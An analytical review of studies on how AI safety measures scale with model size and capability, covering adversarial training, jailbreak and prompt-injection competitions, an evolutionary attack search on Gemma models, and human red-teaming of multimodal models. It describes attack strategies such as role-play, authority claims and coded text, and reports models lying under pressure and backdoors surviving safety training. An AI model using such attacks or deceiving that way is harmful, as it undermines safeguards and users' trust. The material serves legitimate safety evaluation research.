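Howe, McKenzie and colleagues had much more control over the training in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025). They used Pythia models from 7.6 million to nearly 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia is an open family whose developers pretrained every size on the same public data.

Most of the models were classifiers, which label a text instead of writing an answer. One task was to decide whether an email was spam. An attack succeeded if adding a short string to the text made the model change a correct label to a wrong one. Even tiny classifiers can do the task well, and the researchers don't need a judge to decide what counts as harmful.

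In models without safety training, the effect of size varied by task. On film reviews, attacks worked almost every time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a third task, comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

The team then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each example. They still needed more computation in total, because each example takes more computation in a larger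 model.

Larger models also resisted a variation on the attack they had trained against better than smaller ones did. When the team moved the hostile string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones lost more. When the string came at the start, no model size was reliably protected.

This resembles Anthropic's result, in that size helped more once safety training was present. However, learning to label emails correctly under attack is quite different from learning to refuse a dangerous request. Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5's chat models on harmful questions and found the larger ones more robust. They attributed this to safety training, but because they tested the models as released, they could not rule out other differences between the sizes.

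Attackers also benefit from more computing power. At every model size studied, when the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually disappear if the trend continues.

### How the cost of safety training grows

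In October 2026, Canale, in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), proposed a way to measure whether safety training gets easier or harder with size. The alignment burden is the amount of some resource, such as training examples or computing power, that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. Canale models it as

B(N) = aN^α

where N is the size of the model, a is a constant and α determines how fast the burden grows. If α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than the model. If α is above 1, it grows faster, and Canale calls the result alignment debt. The dividing line is 1 only if the developer's safety budget grows in proportion to the model's size.

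Canale estimated α from the data that Howe and colleagues had published on Pythia. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10% on the spam task, without losing more than two percentage points of ordinary accuracy. The estimate was 0.60. For a model ten times larger, this gives

B(10N) ÷ B(N) = 10^0.60 ≈ 4

The larger model needs about four times as much compute for its defence. It needs only about 38% as many training examples, but each takes roughly ten times as much compute to process. Every Pythia model saw the same amount of text, so pretraining also takes about ten times as much compute, and defence is a smaller share of the total. The 95% interval for α is 0.42 to 0.78, so the true multiple for defence compute could be anywhere from 2.6 to 6.

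This estimate of α may be too low. To keep compute similar, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and they strengthened the training attacks more slowly for the small models. This may have made small models seem to need more compute to defend than they do. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same training schedule, the estimate was 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to be of much use. The exponent also depends on the training method. When the training used a weaker attack based on random text, no model reached the target.

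Canale also ran new experiments on Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, using the same corrective training at every size. The exponent was −0.05 for reducing false answers and 0.48 for reducing answers that favour power-seeking and similar behaviour. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, it was about 0.83, but this estimate was uncertain. Canale then tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase. Safety training removed the backdoor quickly when the defender knew the phrase, but otherwise the backdoor survived at four of five sizes.

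The low exponents may not hold for larger models. In both the false-answer and power-seeking experiments, the burden grew faster towards the top of the size range. The advantage on false answers also shrank considerably when Canale measured improvement relative to each model's starting point, because larger models began closer to the target.

Canale proves that this kind of underestimate should be expected when the total burden combines several problems that grow at different rates. Suppose the burden is 9N^0.4 + N^1.2, with N measured in multiples of the smallest model. Going from N = 1 to N = 10 raises it about 3.8 times, which looks like an exponent of 0.58. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it about 15 times, because the faster-growing problem now makes up most of the burden. Someone who tested only the small models would expect the burden of safety training to shrink relative to model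 size, when it eventually grows.

Canale does not say which pattern holds for today's leading models, and the experiments did not measure jailbreak resistance in chat assistants. Canale's survey of earlier research, summarized below, also shows that the direction of the effect depends on the risk.

| Risk | Worse in larger models | Better in larger models | No clear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and other attacks | Prompts packed with examples of bad behaviour need fewer examples to work | RLHF models harder to attack; adversarial training needs fewer examples | No correlation within HarmBench families |
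| Poisoned training data | More susceptible, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | None listed | Safeguards fragile, with no reported size trend |
| Sycophancy | More agreement with the user's views | Less reliance on text alone when answering about images | Common across assistants |
| Truthfulness | Largest base models least truthful on one test | Confidence matches accuracy better | Accuracy rises but honesty does not |
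| Deception and backdoors | Backdoors survive safety training best in the largest models | Less undetected deception when training uses an accurate lie detector | None listed |
| Gaming the training reward | More capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards | Larger reward models are harder to game | Size of the trained model matters little |
| Capability lost to safety training | None listed | Small models lose capability, larger ones can gain | Loss on one language test does not depend on size |

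Most of these comparisons cover two to five model sizes in one family. The jailbreak row has entries in every column. Its entry for RLHF models is Anthropic's 2022 result, which holds for the harmlessness score but not for the attackers' own ratings.

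## Safety scores that follow general capability: the 2024 correlation study

Better data and longer training make models more capable, so a later model is often more capable than an older one of the same size. This complicates any comparison between release dates, because a model can do better on some safety tests just by knowing more and reasoning better. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

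### How the study worked

The team began with a table that had a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability tests, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that a test with widely spread scores would not count more than the others.

They then reduced each model's 12 scores to one with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model:

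capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. Models that do well on one capability test tend to do well on the rest, so this single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models.

Next, the team turned every safety score round, where necessary, so that higher meant safer. They compared each one with the capability score using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. If no models tie, it is

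ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank on one measure and its rank on the other. The result is 100% if both measures put the models in the same order and −100% if one order is the reverse of the other. The team also correlated the safety scores with the computing power used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models.

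Ren and colleagues treated a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the average correlation between two of their capability tests was 67.5%.

The sample contained 27 base models and 26 chat models, all open-weight. Few were older models in the sense used here. Falcon's 7- and 40-billion-parameter versions came out before Llama 2-Chat, which was also included in three sizes. The others came later, among them Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen1.5. Alpaca, Vicuna and MPT were missing, so the study covers the year after Llama 2-Chat better than the models before it. Even within that year, capability did not depend on size alone. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 1.10 for capability, almost the same as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat at 1.21.

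### Which scores followed capability

The table gives some of the results for chat models. A positive figure means that more capable models got safer scores.

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Human preference | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Avoiding misconceptions | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% | 83.1% |
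| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Human-written prompts | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Attacker model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Optimised string | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Resisting sycophancy | Model-written questions | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge | WMDP, biology | −87.5% | −91.1% |

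About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. The 40% threshold is meant to identify tests on which a model can look safer just by being more capable. The bias, jailbreak, sycophancy and hazardous-knowledge tests in the table all fall below it, but some do so only because their correlations are negative. A correlation of −66.8% is below the threshold even though it is as strong as many of the positive correlations.

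The correlation with capability is least surprising for preference scores, because people generally prefer more competent answers. In Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and some of the best base models beat many chat models. A later model's higher score on these benchmarks is not evidence that it is better at refusing harmful requests, although developers often describe such scores as measures of alignment.

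Meta's before-and-after comparison of Llama 2 on TruthfulQA held size and pretraining fixed, but a comparison of scores across generations would not. The correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability also depends heavily on the scoring rule. When Ren and colleagues judged chat models' written answers on truth alone, the correlation was 32.8%. It rose to 72.9% when the answers also had to be informative, as in Meta's version.

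The study found a similar split in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and what turns out to be true. It has two parts:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + average of p(1 − p)

where p is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better. The second model wins only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error alone.

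Several of the same researchers later built a test to measure honesty separately from knowledge, described in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). They first put each model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, such as writing a press statement for a client. They then asked it neutrally about the same fact to establish what it believed, and counted a lie if its statement under pressure contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to know more but lie more often. The scoring may explain part of the correlation with honesty, because a model with no consistent belief about a question could not be counted as lying, and weaker models probably have fewer consistent beliefs.

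More capable models also did worse on sycophancy. The correlation was almost the same for base models (−65.6%) as for chat models (−66.8%), so post-training is unlikely to be the whole cause. An older model could therefore look better than a later one on this test even if their developers had done the same safety work.

### Jailbreak resistance in the 2024 study

Each model's jailbreak score is the share of attacks that failed, so a negative correlation with capability means that attacks worked more often on the more capable models. The requests used in the attacks came from HarmBench. The results differ sharply between base and chat models.

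| Attack | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | −65.5% | −18.2% |
| Human-written prompts | −79.2% | −31.4% |
| Attacker model | −78.7% | −42.8% |
| Optimised string | −61.5% | −28.4% |

Base models have no safety tuning, so a weak one mostly "resists" by failing to produce a coherent answer. Nearly all chat models can produce a coherent answer, and whether they do depends much more on their training. This would explain why the link with capability is weaker among chat models, though the study did not test this explanation.

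Even the weaker link may not be real. With 26 models, chance alone could easily produce a rank correlation of up to about 39% in either direction, and only the attacker-model figure is beyond that. The mix of developers could also have produced the link. The most capable chat model was Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, and Mistral had released its first open model without any moderation mechanism. The heavily tuned Llama 2-Chat models were in the middle of the capability range. A few such cases could make capability look harmful when the models really differed in how much safety work their developers had done.

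### Newer tests of capability and jailbreak resistance

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, which means a straight-line fit on GPQA scores accounts for 9.7% of the variance in resistance across models.

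In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the UK AI Security Institute's team, describes the trend as slightly positive, so more capable models were a little more resistant. Davies and the Institute credit most of the improvement in safeguards to developers' effort and investment. That fits the large differences in how long experts need to break different systems, but the R² can't establish it, because the unexplained nine tenths of the variance also includes measurement error, differences in pretraining and anything else that GPQA does not capture.

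*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition behind the figure. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents built on 22 models to break their rules, and the organisers later reran 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed greatly in how well they resisted the attacks. But o4-mini was not in the competition, so nobody had designed attacks specifically for it, which may have made it look more resistant than it was.

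A second competition gave almost the same result. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, studied attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as emails and web pages. Across 13 models, the correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31 (R² of about 0.10). With so few models, a correlation this size could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among Anthropic's three Claude 4.5 models, the more capable ones were more resistant.

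Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used ordinary jailbreak prompts and measured capability with GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.60) across an expanded sample of 41. After they adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for more than half of the remaining variation in the models' ranks. Equally capable models from different developers can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist jailbreaks.

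The main evidence for a strong link comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who found that the highest success rate any attacker model achieved against a target fell steeply as the target's capability rose (R² = 0.83). But they calculated this figure without four early Llama models, including all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, which were much more resistant than their capability predicted. These models matter most for judging what early safety tuning did. The researchers also gave every target Llama 2's safety instructions, and more capable models may simply have followed them better.

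More capable models resisted attacks less well in the 2024 study but better in the study by Panfilov and colleagues, who nevertheless describe their result as consistent with the earlier one. The other recent studies also suggest, though only weakly, that more capable models resist attacks better. The newer samples contain many closed models whose developers have invested heavily in safety, which may explain the change.

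### Subtracting what capability predicts

A tester can adjust for capability by asking whether a model is safer than others that are equally capable. Suppose that, in a large group of other models, the best-fitting line is

predicted resistance = 50 + 5 × capability score

where resistance is the percentage of attacks that fail. The tester then compares two models with the line.

| | Older model | Later model |
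|---|---|---|
| Capability score | −2 | 4 |
| Predicted resistance | 40% | 70% |
| Actual resistance | 45% | 68% |
| Actual minus predicted | +5 points | −2 points |

The later model's attack resistance rate is 23 percentage points higher than the older model's, but the line relating capability to safety scores predicts a gain of 30 points. After adjustment for capability, the later model scores 7 points lower than the older one. Its higher raw score is no evidence of better safety tuning, since a typical model with the same capability would have scored slightly higher.

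Wang and colleagues did a similar calculation with ranks, removing the part of each safety ranking that capability could predict and correlating what was left. Across 19 models, resistance to jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.72 with AgentHarm, a test of whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, after the team accounted for some models sharing a developer. The correlation suggests that the two tests share something that capability does not explain, probably a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

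The adjustment can be badly wrong if the richest developers both build the most capable models and spend the most on safety. The line then attributes some of the effect of safety tuning to capability. In the example, suppose only 2 of the 5 points per unit come from capability and the other 3 come from the extra safety work that usually accompanies it. Capability then accounts for a gain of 12 points instead of 30. After adjustment, the later model is 11 points better than the older one instead of 7 points worse. Readers cannot tell from published scores which split is right, because developers rarely disclose how much safety work they did.

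Models from one family are also not independent data points, because they share data, training methods and often weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that attacks transferred particularly well between related models. Eight of the 26 chat models in the 2024 study were different sizes of Qwen1.5, and all 26 came from only eight developers. Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and a test of recognising safe behaviour, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models the correlation was 0.02, and leaving out one developer's models gave values from −0.22 to 0.39, depending on the developer.

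A low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge in *Safetywashing*. A test that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero. Wang and colleagues give a less obvious example from R-Judge, in which a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. The share of safe records that a model labels correctly had a correlation of only 0.16 with its MMLU score, but a model that labeled every record safe would get a perfect score on this measure.

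## Successive releases of the same families: Gemma 1 to 4 and eight multimodal models

A change in the attack success rate has fewer possible causes when the models come from one developer, because a company usually keeps much of its data, staff and safety policy from one release to the next. Two studies from 2026 compared successive models. Mitra had a program search for new attacks on each of four generations of Google's Gemma, while Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same 726 prompts to models from four developers and then to their successors. Both studies found some newer models less safe than the ones they replaced, but both findings depend heavily on what counts as a successful attack.

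### A search that adapts to each model

Mitra used a quality-diversity search, which looks for many different successful attacks instead of a single best one. Each attack combined a harmful request from HarmBench with one of six strategies, such as role-play or a claim of authority, and one of six writing styles, from plain English to simple codes. The program kept a grid of 288 cells, one for each combination of strategy, writing style and type of harm.

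In each round, the program sent a batch of attacks to the Gemma model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 acted as judge and scored each response from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (both harmful and relevant). An attack replaced the one already in its cell if it scored higher. The program then altered and recombined attacks from the grid to make the next batch.

Mitra ran the search three times on each model, using a different random seed each time. Each run had 200 rounds of 50 attacks, or 10,000 attempts. The method can expose a model with no safeguards. In Mitra's earlier *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026), every strategy worked on Devstral-small-2, a small open-weight coding model without dedicated safety training.

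The attack success rate in this study is the share of filled cells whose best attack worked. With 10,000 attempts and 288 cells, each cell gets about 35 attempts on average, so the Gemma rates can't be compared with HarmBench's, which count single attempts. They can be compared with each other because the study ran the same search with the same budget on every model.

### What the search found

The table gives the non-refusal rate from the first version of Mitra's paper and the harmful-response rate from the November 2026 revision.

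| Model | Parameters | Image input | Non-refusal rate | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | No | 59.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | No | 45.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | Yes | 68.7% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | Yes | 33.9% | 12.3% |

Gemma 3 was the least safe of the four and Gemma 4 the safest by either count. Someone who tested only Gemma 1 and Gemma 4 would have seen what looked like steady improvement and missed the setback in between.

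Harmful responses about cybercrime dominated in the first three Gemma generations and nearly vanished in Gemma 4. However, 52.8% of Gemma 4's misinformation cells still contained harmful responses. If all seven harm categories had the same number of cells, misinformation would account for about 60% of Gemma 4's harmful responses.

This may reflect Google's policy as much as any failure of its training. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) list the content that safety tuning was meant to prevent, including child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. Neither list includes copyright or misinformation in general, though the Gemma 3 list includes medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. HarmBench covers copyright and misinformation, so a model can score badly in those categories because its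 developer never tried to make it refuse such requests.

Mitra also sent each model 400 HarmBench requests without evolving them. The evolved attacks raised the non-refusal rate by only 7 to 14 percentage points over these plain requests, which implies a plain-request rate of 55% to 62% for Gemma 3 and 31% to 39% for Gemma 2. The plain requests are a static benchmark, and they showed the setback in Gemma 3, although the first version of the paper claimed that static benchmarks could not detect it.

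### What the revision changed

In the revision, Mitra found that counting every non-refusal as a success had overstated how often attacks produced harmful responses two- to threefold when they ran against the model they had evolved on. The four models stayed in the same order, but Gemma 2's safety advantage over Gemma 1 shrank from 14 percentage points to about 2 when only harmful responses were counted. The standard deviation across Gemma 2's three runs was much larger, at 10.6 points.

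The correction had an even larger effect on transfer, which the old count had inflated by a factor of 6 to 16. Mitra measured transfer by replaying the attacks evolved on one generation against the others. The first version counted 44% to 46% of attacks from other generations as successful on Gemma 3, and 14% to 18% on Gemma 4. After the correction, the rate of harmful success was 1.4% to 7.9% across all pairs of generations, and 1.4% to 2.8% for attacks replayed on Gemma 4.

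In the first version's figures, 49% to 52% of attacks from other generations succeeded on Gemma 1. These figures do not support its description of Gemma 3 as the easiest target for such attacks.

The low transfer rates are more likely to result from how the search selects attacks than from Google fixing each generation's weaknesses in the next. The search keeps the best of dozens of attempts, which favors attacks that suit one model very closely. Some attempts also succeed by luck or because the judge made a mistake, and neither kind of success is likely to recur on another model. Fixes in later generations cannot explain why attacks from newer models also rarely produced harmful responses from older ones.

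### Which count is better evidence?

The non-refusal rate can be misleading. Gemma 4's rate averaged 48% for cybercrime, but almost none of its responses were harmful, so nearly all of those non-refusals must have been harmless.

However, refusals are much easier for judges to recognise than harm. When Mitra had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judge 52 of the responses again, it agreed with the original judge on 96.2% of refusal judgements. On harm, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.15 out of a possible 1. The original judge had classified all the copyright responses in the sample as harmful, while the larger model classified half as harmful.

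The harmful-response rate is the more relevant measure, but the non-refusal rate is more reliable. Both rates put the four Gemma models in the same order, so the ranking is more credible than either set of percentages. However, the same judge produced both rates, so they are not independent. A sample of 52 responses is also too small to show whether the judge was harsher on one generation than on another, and people did not check the labels.

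A model that becomes better at reading codes and following complicated instructions could also give more harmful responses without refusing less often. About 36% of Gemma 1's non-refusals were harmful, compared with 49% of Gemma 3's. This may be because Gemma 3 was better at carrying out the requests it didn't refuse, though the judge's errors could also explain the difference.

### Three runs are too few for significance

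The first version of the paper reported that Gemma 3 was significantly less safe than Gemma 2 (p = 0.030). A p-value of 0.030 means that if the two models were equally easy to attack, a difference at least this large would occur 3% of the time. Three runs per model are too few to support the claim that Gemma 3 is significantly less safe, as a simple count shows.

If the models were equally easy to attack, the six results would be interchangeable, and any three of them would be as likely as any other three to belong to Gemma 3. The number of ways to choose three results from six is

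6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20

The most extreme outcome is that Gemma 3 has the three highest rates. A two-sided test also counts the opposite extreme, in which Gemma 3 has the three lowest. That makes 2 of 20 splits, so p cannot be below 0.10, however large the gap. A one-sided test could reach 0.05, but only if the tester had predicted before the experiment that the newer model would be worse.

Mitra got the smaller value from a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed differences to estimate how much they vary. Three differences allow only ten distinct samples, so the result is weak evidence of how the search would behave in a fourth run. The revised paper drops the claim of significance and calls the result directional, noting that Gemma 3 had a higher rate than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 with every seed.

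Results for a single category could vary widely between runs. Gemma 4's non-refusal rates for cybercrime were 2.8%, 50.0% and 91.7% with the three seeds. More runs would give steadier estimates, but only for the one copy of each model tested. A second model trained in the same way might respond differently to the search.

### What else changed between Gemma generations

Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, so Mitra suggests that this change may have disrupted the safety behaviour that earlier generations had learned for text. Mitra's evidence includes the claim that harassment, a common focus of safety training, did not get much worse. But the non-refusal rate for harassment rose from 22.2% in Gemma 2 to 28.7% in Gemma 3, so the pattern is similar even there.

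Google made many other changes in Gemma 3. Google DeepMind reports a new mixture of training data with more languages, a much longer context and a different attention design, which determines how the model uses earlier parts of a text. It also describes a "novel post-training approach", with rewards for mathematics, coding and following instructions, alongside training to reduce harmfulness. Any of these changes could have weakened refusals. Gemma 3 was also more capable. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 40.9% on the GPQA science questions, compared with 28.8% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

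The harmful-response rate rose and then fell, so no factor that increased with every generation, such as model size, can explain the results by itself unless its effect changed direction. Image input could explain the rise in Gemma 3 but not the fall in Gemma 4, which also accepts images. A combination of causes is quite possible. For example, image training could have weakened Gemma 3's safeguards, and Google could have repaired them with better safety tuning in Gemma 4.

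Google DeepMind's report on Gemma 4 gives some support for better safety tuning. It describes major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, with few unjustified refusals. Google tested the models without filters and found minimal policy violations at every size, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, so the larger size of the model Mitra tested probably does not fully explain the improvement. However, the report gives no violation rates, and Gemma 4 also added a mode in which the model reasons before it answers, which could explain some of the improvement. For Gemma 3, Google reported a low violation rate but no comparison with Gemma 2.

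Mitra could have separated some of these factors with the released models. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 both have versions with 27 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 both have versions with 12 billion, so comparing these pairs would have held size nearly constant. The smallest Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, has no image encoder. Testing it could have shown whether a text-only model from the same generation had the same weaknesses, although the test would have been imperfect because that model is also much smaller than the others.

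### The same prompts for two generations

Ford and colleagues at the data company Appen used people both to write the attacks and to judge the responses. Twenty-six professional red teamers wrote 363 prompts that combined text with an image, each with a text-only equivalent that used the same attack strategy. The prompts asked for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour.

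In the first phase, the team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Mistral's Pixtral 12B and Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) had already reported these results. In the second phase, the team repeated the test on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Annotators rated responses from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful") without knowing which model had written them.

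The main totals are consistent. With 726 prompts and four models, each phase produced 2,904 responses, and the 47,408 ratings from the first phase and 34,848 from the second add up to the stated 82,256. But the main text gives Claude Sonnet 3.5 success rates below 3% for both kinds of prompt, while the appendix gives 5% with images and 12% for text alone. The appendix figures are more believable because they are much closer to the ratings and to the earlier paper.

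Ford and colleagues report that the attack success rate rose by 8 percentage points for GPT and 10 for Claude, and fell by 7 for Pixtral and 5 for Qwen. The rise for Claude is probably nearer 8 points, because the paper uses a starting rate of 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, but the rate calculated from the ratings is 10.7%, and Van Doren and Ford had reported about 11%.

### Mild harm and serious harm

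The paper's attack success rates match the share of individual ratings above "not at all harmful", although the paper describes them as the share of attacks that worked. A rating of "mildly harmful", which the scale defines as minor and negligible, therefore counts as a success. The next table shows the rates recalculated from the published ratings, under the original threshold and a stricter one. The last column shows how often annotators marked a response as a default refusal, a generic statement that the model could not help.

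| Model | Any harm | Moderate harm or worse | Default refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 15.2% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.6% | 12.7% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10.7% | 5.7% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.1% | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| Pixtral 12B | 62.4% | 53.4% | 2.1% |
| Pixtral Large | 54.9% | 43.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 38.6% | 30.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen Omni | 33.9% | 26.9% | 40.0% |

The stricter threshold reverses the result for GPT. GPT-5 got many more "mildly harmful" ratings than GPT-4o, but the share of ratings at "moderately harmful" or above fell from 15.2% for GPT-4o to 12.7% for GPT-5. "Extremely harmful" ratings fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. Claude still got worse, but by 2.5 percentage points instead of about 8. Pixtral and Qwen improved at both thresholds.

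According to the refusal column, GPT-4o gave a generic refusal most of the time, while GPT-5 almost never did. Still, 73% of GPT-5's ratings were for responses that engaged with the prompt in some way and were not at all harmful. A fuller response gives annotators more to object to than a flat refusal, which could explain the increase in mild harm.

These models also show more clearly than Gemma that non-refusals are poor evidence of harm. If a tester counted only default refusals as safe, GPT-5 would appear to fail 99.6% of the time and GPT-4o 37% of the time. Some of GPT-5's other responses were no doubt refusals with an explanation, so a more careful count would give it a lower failure rate. Still, a tester who used a program to search for stock refusal phrases would probably conclude that GPT-5 had lost nearly all of its safety tuning.

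Ford and colleagues' table shows that GPT-4o and Qwen VL Plus gave more default refusals than Claude Sonnet 3.5, and that Qwen Omni gave far more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. They nevertheless write that Claude refused more than the other models in both phases, and attribute its low harm scores to high refusal rates. About three quarters of the ratings for each Claude model were of harmless responses that were not default refusals.

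### Text and image attacks

The overall rates don't show the large differences between prompts with and without images. These figures come from the paper's appendix and count any harm as success.

| Family | Text only, older model | Text only, newer model | With image, older model | With image, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 30% | 26% | 9% | 27% |
| Claude | 12% | 20% | 5% | 19% |
| Pixtral | 63% | 60% | 61% | 50% |
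| Qwen | 31% | 33% | 47% | 35% |

GPT became slightly safer with text and much less safe with images, so its overall rise of 8 points doesn't describe either change. GPT-4o seems to have avoided harm mainly by refusing to engage with image prompts. In the team's statistical model, its probability of a default refusal was 83% for prompts with an image and 40% for text alone. For GPT-5, both were below 1%. GPT-5's rates for the two kinds of prompt are almost equal, as are Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

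Qwen's improvement came entirely from image prompts. It is hard to interpret because Qwen Omni also handles audio and so may not be a direct successor to Qwen VL Plus. Pixtral Large is much larger than Pixtral 12B as well as newer. Ford and colleagues accessed all eight models through their developers' interfaces and could not see what filters, if any, were around them. They therefore do not attribute the changes to particular training methods.

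### Different people judged the two generations

Both phases used the same prompts, but the annotators changed. Seventeen people rated the first generation of models and twelve rated the second. The paper's refusal analysis includes 29 participants, the sum of the two groups, so it seems no one rated both generations. If the second group was stricter, the newer models would look worse even if they behaved the same as the older ones.

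The team's statistical model allows for individual annotators being strict or lenient, but it can compare the two groups only by assuming that they were similar on average. This makes comparisons between phases less certain, with standard errors of about 0.24 when GPT-4o is compared with the second-phase models and about 0.06 when it is compared with the other first-phase models.

Some results suggest that the second group used the scale differently. The share of "mildly harmful" ratings rose for GPT, Claude and Pixtral, even though Pixtral's overall harm fell. It fell slightly for Qwen, so a general increase in strictness cannot fully explain the changes. Annotators also agreed least on GPT-5 and the two Claude models, with agreement between 0.28 and 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Measures like this can be low because most ratings fall in one category, and a measure that allows for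 this was above 0.9 for all three models. But annotators across the study disagreed most often about whether a response was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful, which is where the paper draws the line between failure and success.

The improvement in Pixtral is the most convincing of the four changes because it is fairly large at both thresholds, and stricter annotators would have made it look smaller. The rise in Claude's rate is plausible but could be partly due to the change in annotators. For GPT, the evidence for a change in the kind of response is clearer than the evidence for a loss of safety. The team could have checked whether the second group of annotators was stricter by giving them a sample of first-phase responses mixed in with the new ones.

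### Fixed or adaptive attacks

When two models receive the same prompts, a difference between them cannot come from one having faced harder questions. The tester can also compare their responses prompt by prompt to see which ones changed. Ford and colleagues could cleanly separate text attacks from image attacks because every prompt had a matched counterpart and every model received both.

Fixed prompts become a weaker test over time because developers can train on published examples and attackers invent methods that the prompts do not cover. Prompts designed for older models may also make newer ones look safer than they are, as may have happened with o4-mini in the agent competition. A falling attack success rate on a fixed set may therefore mean only that the developer has dealt with earlier attacks. A rise is harder to dismiss, since newer models should have the advantage.

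An adaptive search avoids much of this problem by looking for each model's own weaknesses. But each Gemma model then faced a different final set of attacks. The wide spread between seeds shows that results also depend on how well the search went, so a model can look safer because its search got stuck. The judge also has more influence, because the search keeps whatever the judge scores highly, even when the score is wrong.

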